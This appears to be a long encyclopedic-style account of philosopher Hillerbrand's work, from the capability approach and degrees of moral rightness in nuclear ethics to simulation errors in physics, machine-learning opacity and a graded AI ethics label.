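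Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten that every person is entitled to, including life, bodily health and control over one's environment, while Sen leaves the choice to public debate. The dispute has practical consequences for technology designers. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* favours Nussbaum, because designers without a substantive ethical theory may mistake what users value for what users ought to value, and cannot justify trading one value against another. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* objects that experts have already filled in Nussbaum's list, leaving users little to discuss.

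Hillerbrand had already used the capability approach at Aachen. In 2011 she published a framework for social life cycle assessment with Reitinger, Dumke and Barosevcic. A life cycle assessment adds up a product's effects from mining to disposal, and the social version covers effects on people, such as the miners. Before assessors count accidents or wages, they need to know which effects matter and why. The four drew on Sen's version of the approach to answer this.

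### Right to a degree

At Delft, Hillerbrand applied the approach to nuclear power in *Nuclear power is neither right nor wrong* (2014), written with her co-editor Martin Peterson. The paper addresses a debate between those who consider the technology necessary and those who consider it unacceptable. They propose that both sides should concede something, because nuclear power is right to some degree and wrong to some degree. In the subtitle they call this a *tertium datur*, Latin for "there is a third possibility", which reverses an old rule of logic that there is none.

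In the later book *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson discusses single acts that are partly right and partly wrong at once. This is different from how serious a wrong is. Almost everyone agrees that murder is more seriously wrong than speeding, but both can still be entirely wrong. The book also lists nuclear power among the controversies it might soften. The underlying theory, from Peterson's *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), is a form of consequentialism in which the rightness of an act depends on several moral aspects that nobody can convert into a common measure. An act is entirely right only if no aspect counts against it.

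Suppose that the two aspects are total well-being and equality, and that someone has to choose between three acts that affect Alice and Bob.

| Act | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total | Gap | Degree of rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 | 100 | 98 | 0.5 |
| B | 50 | 49 | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A has the highest total, C is perfectly equal, and B comes very close on both counts. No act is best on both counts, so all three are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. The last column gives Peterson's example of the degrees that a follower of the theory might assign, where 1 means entirely right. B rightly does well. But A and C receive the same degree, although both Alice and Bob are worse off under C than under A. If equality can make up for that, the example counts equality wrongly.

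The capability approach gives the theory more plausible aspects. Hillerbrand and Peterson argue that the approach is compatible with degrees of rightness and supports them. It recognises many things that people should be able to do and be, and a large gain in one does not simply cancel a loss in another. A reactor can keep homes warm and hospitals running without the smoke from a coal-fired plant, but an accident can drive people out of their home town for decades, and the waste will burden people who are not yet born. If every other source of electricity also does worse than some rival on at least one capability, no choice is entirely right.

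However, the capability approach does not require judging policies by degree. Nussbaum thinks governments must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each capability on her list, so a policy could simply pass or fail that test.

Most moral theories treat rightness as all or nothing. In standard consequentialism, an act is right if no alternative has better consequences, and otherwise it is wrong. Peterson's theory allows degrees of rightness, and its critics have defended part of the all-or-nothing view with an example adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Joe is driving to a lunch he has promised to attend when a child runs into the road and, through no fault of his own, he hits the child. He can stay and help or keep his promise. Obviously he should help. But the promise counts morally against helping, so on Peterson's theory helping is not entirely right and driving on to lunch is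 not entirely wrong. Peterson even suggests that people in such conflicts choose at random, with better odds for the act that is more right, which would leave a small chance that Joe drives on.

The coin is the easiest part to give up, but there is a deeper problem. If an act is partly wrong, there should be something better the agent could have done. Joe did the best anyone could. He may regret the missed lunch and owes his friend an explanation, but this does not make him guilty. Likewise, if a government chooses nuclear power after comparing every way of supplying electricity and finding it the best available, a critic who calls the choice partly wrong has no better one to recommend. Supporters of all-or-nothing theories can agree that nuclear power has good and bad sides while denying that this makes the decision itself partly right.

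Philosophers who think rightness comes in degrees object that, under an all-or-nothing theory, an act goes from right to wrong if its consequences are even slightly worse than the best. In *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism*, the philosopher Roger Crisp defends the standard all-or-nothing view against this charge of "deontic leaps". He also argues that Peterson could avoid certain problems about equality with fewer concepts.

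Peterson later looked for support in how people talk about morality, using three surveys of American students and voters. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave the statement that moral rightness comes in degrees average ratings of 5.4 to 5.7, and the same claim about mathematical truth 2.2 to 2.7. But when one survey described a man who gets a job by lying about his qualifications, 91 per cent called the act simply wrong. People evidently make both graded and all-or-nothing moral judgments. The surveys cannot show whether someone who calls an act "a bit wrong" means that it is wrong to some degree or only that it has a regrettable side.

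Other philosophers have since returned to a plain verdict on nuclear power. In *Ethics of Nuclear Energy in Times of Climate Change*, Friederich and Boudry (2022) compare energy strategies by three ethical criteria, chosen to appeal to people with different moral theories. They conclude that investment in nuclear energy, as part of a broader mix, is ethically required to reduce the risk that the world fails to give up fossil fuels in time. Hillerbrand and Peterson could accept most of this reasoning and still object to the word "required". A government would build the same reactors either way, but one that thinks the decision is partly wrong has more reason to ask what it owes the people who live next to them.

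## Simulation, machine learning and AI ethics at Karlsruhe, since 2015

Hillerbrand came to KIT in 2015 and headed its Institute of Philosophy until 2016. According to ITAS, she currently holds a professorship in the ethics of technology and the philosophy of science, leads the ITAS research group on the philosophy of engineering, technology assessment and science (PhilETAS), and heads the KIT Academy for Responsible Research, Teaching and Innovation (ARRTI). ARRTI held its kick-off meeting in October 2020 and teaches ethics to students and researchers. Hillerbrand became a full member of acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering, in 2020.

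She and Armin Grunwald, the head of ITAS, edited the 2021 edition of the *Handbuch Technikethik*, a German reference work on the ethics of technology that Grunwald first published in 2013. She contributed to its chapters on virtue ethics, 3D printing and automated driving, among others.

### The third practice turn

In 2016 Hillerbrand called on philosophers to help design technologies instead of only criticising them afterwards. She made the case in a chapter on risk with Sabine Roeser, a co-editor of the *Handbook of Risk Theory*, and alone in *Von einer dritten empirischen Wende in der Technikethik*. She and Roeser call this a third "practice turn". The first came in the 1960s, when social scientists began to study what engineers actually do, which led to the discipline of science and technology studies. The second came when philosophers took up the same study after a publication by Peter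 Kroes and Anthonie Meijers in 2000. The third aims to change engineering practice, not only to understand it as the first two did, by bringing ethical expertise into a project while the product can still be altered.

Hillerbrand's main example is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn first developed for information technology. Suppose a team is designing an electricity meter that sends a reading every minute. A stranger could tell from the readings when the residents are out. A philosopher on the team asks what privacy is supposed to protect, a social scientist finds out what residents want, and an engineer checks whether the grid could manage with one reading a day. They repeat these steps as the design develops. A survey alone cannot establish whether the meter is morally acceptable, because people accept many things that fall short of moral standards.

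Hillerbrand gives two reasons why engineers cannot simply describe a technology's effects and leave ethicists to judge them later. One is that scientists have to decide which errors to risk. If 10 of 1,000 turbine blades are cracked, one test might find all 10 but also reject 50 sound blades, while another might find only 8 but reject just 5 sound ones. To choose between the tests, an engineer has to judge whether putting two cracked blades into service is worse than scrapping 45 more sound ones.

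Charles West Churchman and Richard Rudner argued around 1950 that scientists make such value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Heather Douglas objected in 2000 that scientists have already chosen a test by the time they report a probability. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that the engineer should report the error rates of both tests and let the airline choose. That would work for the blades, but it is much harder when a result depends on thousands of small choices by specialists who cannot check one another's work. Hillerbrand rightly points out that much of modern science and engineering is like this.

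Her other reason is that engineers use what philosophers call thick terms, words that describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a heating system "sustainable" says something about its emissions and also praises it. "Safe" and "efficient" work the same way. This argument is weaker, since a careful author can state the emissions and leave out the praise.

In the 2008 climate paper, Hillerbrand and Ghil wanted decision makers to supply the values and scientists to do the calculations. The 2016 chapter describes a similar division of labour at the IPCC and rejects the assumption behind it.

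Hillerbrand wants engineers to recognise ethical problems themselves, because there will never be enough ethicists for every design team. She wants them to have *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. People who have it notice when a situation raises a moral question, and can apply a general rule, such as the precautionary principle, to the case in front of them. Knowing the main ethical theories helps, but Hillerbrand thinks students acquire phronesis mostly through role play, stories and practical experience. Her model is medicine, where ethics is already compulsory for students in Germany.

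ARRTI has put some of this into practice in a five-month product development course at KIT, where student teams attend ethics lectures and a workshop, then discuss their own projects in 90-minute meetings. One student reported a different sense of an engineer's responsibility afterwards. A comparison of products from teams with and without the training would be better evidence of its effect.

### An effect that was not there

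The choices behind a scientific result are especially hard to see when a computer has helped to produce it. Hillerbrand had worked on this problem at Delft. In *Order out of Chaos?* (2012) she sorts simulations by their purpose. Scientists use some to explore equations that they cannot solve on paper, some to forecast complex systems such as the weather, and some to replace or interpret experiments. The turbulence research in Nice is an example of this last use, because a computer can isolate the inertia of particles from gravity, which is impossible in a laboratory. Hillerbrand thinks that only the purely mathematical kind of simulation could lack empirical content, though some philosophers have claimed that all simulations do.

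Her case study is a false discovery from HERMES, an experiment in Hamburg in which physicists fired electrons at gases to study the inside of protons and neutrons. In 2000 they reported that, under certain conditions, the ratio of the scattering rates of nitrogen and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, was far lower than other experiments had suggested. Theorists published explanations, but a few years later the HERMES team announced that the effect did not exist.

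The error was in a correction for background events. Sometimes an electron bounced off without breaking anything up and gave off a high-energy photon. The photon often hit the pipe around the beam and set off a shower of particles that kept the detector from recording the event. The physicists had left the pipe out of their simulation, so it showed the detector recording these events. As a result, they subtracted background that was not in their data, and they subtracted more for nitrogen because its nucleus has a larger charge.

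To illustrate with invented numbers how this creates an effect, suppose the detector records 1,000 genuine events from each gas and no background. If the simulation predicts 20 background events for deuterium and 200 for nitrogen, the physicists subtract these and are left with 980 and 800. The ratio of nitrogen to deuterium events drops from 1 to 0.82, although the two gases behaved identically.

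The simulation used the *Monte Carlo method*, in which a computer draws random numbers many times and combines the results. Hillerbrand explains it with a circle that just fits inside a square. If someone scatters sand evenly over the square, the share of grains that land in the circle is close to π/4, so counting grains gives an estimate of π. She concludes that this randomness did not cause the problem at HERMES, and compares the missing pipe to a fly that gets between a telescope and a star.

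Hillerbrand follows the philosophers Pierre Duhem and Michael Heidelberger in holding that an experiment can reveal new phenomena only if the experimenter causally manipulates something. She concludes that if random steps help to produce the data, physicists can keep this view only by accepting that causes themselves are probabilistic. However, estimating π by counting randomly scattered grains of sand does not make π random. The random draws are a way of calculating, and as Hillerbrand mentions in a note, computers often replace them with completely deterministic sequences. Particle physicists may well need probabilistic causes, but that is because their theory treats the collisions themselves as chance events.

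### Epistemic risk at the collider

Hillerbrand returned to particle physics in *Ahead of Evidence* (2025), written with Marianne van Panhuys, whose doctorate she supervised. It concerns risks to knowledge at the Large Hadron Collider, whose safety case she had criticised in 2008. Philosophers have mostly discussed *inductive risk*, the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *Beyond the Risk of Error* (2025), van Panhuys explains that the broader category of *epistemic risk* also covers ignorance and results that are unfit for their purpose, and that it arises long before anyone tests a hypothesis.

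Their case is a search for collisions that produce four top quarks. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the collider's large detectors, expected one such event for every 70,000 pairs of top quarks. Top quarks decay almost immediately, so physicists have to infer them from their decay products. They first choose which products to look for. Then they simulate both the four-top events and the background events that resemble them, which requires a model of how quarks turn into sprays of ordinary particles. There are two main kinds, and the choice depends partly on the available software. Finally, they decide how strictly to select events.

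Dividing the number of signal events by the square root of the number of background events gives a rough measure of how clearly a signal stands out. For example, a loose selection that kept 40 four-top events and 400 background events would give 40/20, or 2. A strict selection that kept 20 four-top events and 40 background events would give about 3.2. Particle physicists speak of "evidence" from 3 upwards and of "observation" from 5, so the strict selection would allow them to report evidence, although it would keep only half as many four-top events.

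But the background figure of 40 comes from the simulation. If the true figure is 60, the detector would record the same 60 events even with no four-top collisions. An early choice of model can thus lead to a false discovery much later. Van Panhuys calls such risks "delayed", and others "compound" or "intertwined".

Physicists know about much of this. They routinely repeat an analysis with a different model and report the difference as a systematic uncertainty. Van Panhuys and Hillerbrand start from the uncertainties that ATLAS reported, but their framework is broader because it also includes the choices that nobody thinks of varying. The HERMES team, for example, could not have estimated the uncertainty due to a pipe they had forgotten, though it is less clear that a list of types of risk would have reminded them of it.

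### Prediction without explanation

Programmers who write a simulation have to state how they think a system works. With machine learning, they let a program find patterns in data, and often cannot say why it gives a particular answer. Philosophers call such a program opaque. A project description from the German Research Foundation (DFG) presents machine learning as a trade-off in which complex data become simpler but opacity increases.

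Florian Boge, Paul Grünke and Hillerbrand edited a special issue of *Minds and Machines* (Volume 32, 2022) on whether science is moving towards prediction without explanation, following a workshop on the same question. For example, a program trained on old tide tables might predict high tide perfectly without any reference to the Moon, but it could not predict what the tides would be like if the Moon were closer, as Newton's theory can. The call for papers on PhilEvents stated only that machine learning does not seem to explain in the way that theories or traditional models do.

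In *Beyond Opacity* (2021), a two-page conference paper apparently written with Grünke and a colleague named Schweer, Hillerbrand looks at the choices people make around the program when they define the problem, decide how to measure its concepts, select and prepare the data, and pick an algorithm. She later illustrated the danger of such choices with COMPAS, software that estimates how likely offenders in the United States are to reoffend.

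Such a choice can go wrong when the police patrol one district more heavily than another. Suppose 30 of every 100 released offenders in each district commit another crime, and the police catch 20 of the 30 in the heavily patrolled district but only 10 in the other. A program trained on arrests will rate people from the first district as twice as dangerous. Even a short, transparent formula would make this mistake, because someone chose to treat arrests as a measure of crimes, though opacity makes the mistake harder to notice.

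### From values to grades

Hillerbrand's work on AI ethics is the most detailed example of what she wanted from the third practice turn. It began with the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a framework for turning ethical values into something people can check. The German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. Grünke and Hillerbrand were members and helped develop its ethics label.

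The framework is called VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. In the version revised in 2022, one value is transparency, and one criterion for it is that the developers document how the system operates. An indicator is a question that tests the criterion, such as whether the developers have documented the system's characteristics. The observables are the possible answers, graded from A to G. Assessors combine the grades step by step into a single letter for each value, which appears on a label like a fridge's energy efficiency label.

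Désirée Martin and Michael W. Schmidt, both also at KIT, revised this with Hillerbrand in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). They object that values describe desirable states but do not specify what a developer should do, so they add *principles*, which guide action, between values and criteria, turning VCIO into VPCIO. They keep only well-being, justice and understanding as values and reclassify transparency, privacy and accountability as principles.

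Their main case is a robot from KIARA, a project funded by the German research ministry. Emergency crews would send it ahead of them into an area where there might be a dangerous radioactive source. It uses AI to detect people and hazard symbols. For this robot, one path through the model looks like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Well-being |
| Principle | Enhancing autonomy |
| Criterion | Enhancing human decision making |
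| Indicator | Does the system encourage the user to make decisions? |
| Observable | Grade A: it fully supports autonomous decisions |

To earn the A, the robot must give its operator all the relevant information and not push any of the options it suggests. The operator must also be able to choose something else just as easily.

Combining the grades is the difficult part, because good grades can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the robot gets a D for protection against attacks, where Martin and colleagues think a rescue robot needs at least a C. They treat this question as a *negative anchor*, meaning the whole criterion fails if the answer is not good enough. But if assessors then combine the grades as usual, the D becomes a C at the next level and a B after that, so the robot gets a B for well-being. The alternative is to keep the D at every level.

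Whether a poor grade for non-discrimination should also lower the overall grade for justice depends on the use. In another example from Martin and colleagues, the robot detects 95 per cent of white people but only 50 per cent of people of colour, so it overlooks people of colour ten times as often. They argue that this failure should lower the grade for justice as a whole, because lives are at stake. If an app for swapping faces in photos works less well for people of colour, they think it may be enough to lower the grade for non-discrimination and say so openly.

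These examples are thought experiments with invented detection rates. Martin and colleagues describe the model as highly acceptable, but they do not report that anyone has used it to grade a finished robot, or that independent assessors would give the same letter grades. They acknowledge that the list of observables is incomplete and that users must adapt the model to each system. The earlier framework is listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but the listing does not show that it has been tested, and its developers concede there that it does not answer every question.

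Critics of such schemes say that clear rules can turn ethics into one more technical task, with too little discussion of what the principles mean and who decides. Another objection is that principle-based approaches offer no justified way to trade one principle against another. This applies to the label, because combining grades trades the principles against one another. Negative anchors help, but someone has to choose them and decide how far a failure should spread. Martin and colleagues leave the choice of anchors to another body, which would then make the hardest ethical decisions.

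### Public statements on AI

Hillerbrand spoke about AI to the heads of Europe's universities of technology in Vienna in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the start of *Designing AI and Digital Technologies for Humanity* (2022), she noted that much of the debate was about future AI. She set this aside because she considered current and foreseeable systems more urgent for her audience.

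She listed risks including deepfakes, autonomous weapons, attacks on the electricity grid, job losses and entrenched social injustice. She sorted them into misuse and unintended consequences, and argued that in this respect AI resembles any other technology. She found AI distinctive because it helps people deal with complexity while also adding to it. A program can forecast natural hazards that nobody could calculate by hand, but its users may not understand how it does so. She therefore thought responsibility falls mainly on developers, and that engineering students need more training in ethics. She also wanted people to use AI to care for others better, not only to guard against its dangers.

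The talk is hard to reconcile with the ethics label. Hillerbrand said that satisfactory regulation, for example through ISO standards, was out of reach because so much depends on the details of a design. Yet she and her co-authors later offered the VPCIO model as a possible standard for regulating AI. The two positions are compatible if the model only organises the judgement of well-trained people, but then a letter on a label is less informative to a buyer than it seems.

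Hillerbrand spent years at the Future of Humanity Institute, but there is no sign that she later made a statement on advanced AI or on catastrophes it might cause. ITAS's list of her publications and talks, which runs to June 2026, has no title on either subject. On the related question of AI systems' moral status as agents, the 2025 paper is based on the assumption that they probably cannot be fully responsible for what they do, which is why people have to monitor them from outside. In 2026 the Institute for Ethics in Technology in Hamburg announced her as a contributor to a June conference on how ethical reflection can guide innovation.

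### Energy and the Earth

Hillerbrand has also continued her work on energy. *Energy and the Good Life* (2021), written with colleagues, uses the capability approach as the basis for a right to energy services, such as light and warm rooms.

*Shallow vs. Deep Geoethics*, a 2024 paper she also co-wrote, argues for moving beyond human-centred views in geoethics, the study of how people ought to treat the Earth. The title echoes the philosopher Arne Naess, who called environmentalism "shallow" if it protects nature only for people's benefit. A purely human-centred ethics gives little reason to object if a quarry destroys a cave full of life that nobody will ever visit or miss. The argument goes beyond Hillerbrand and Ghil's 2008 climate paper, but the objection they raised there still applies: a mining law based on the deeper view would have to convince people who do not share it.
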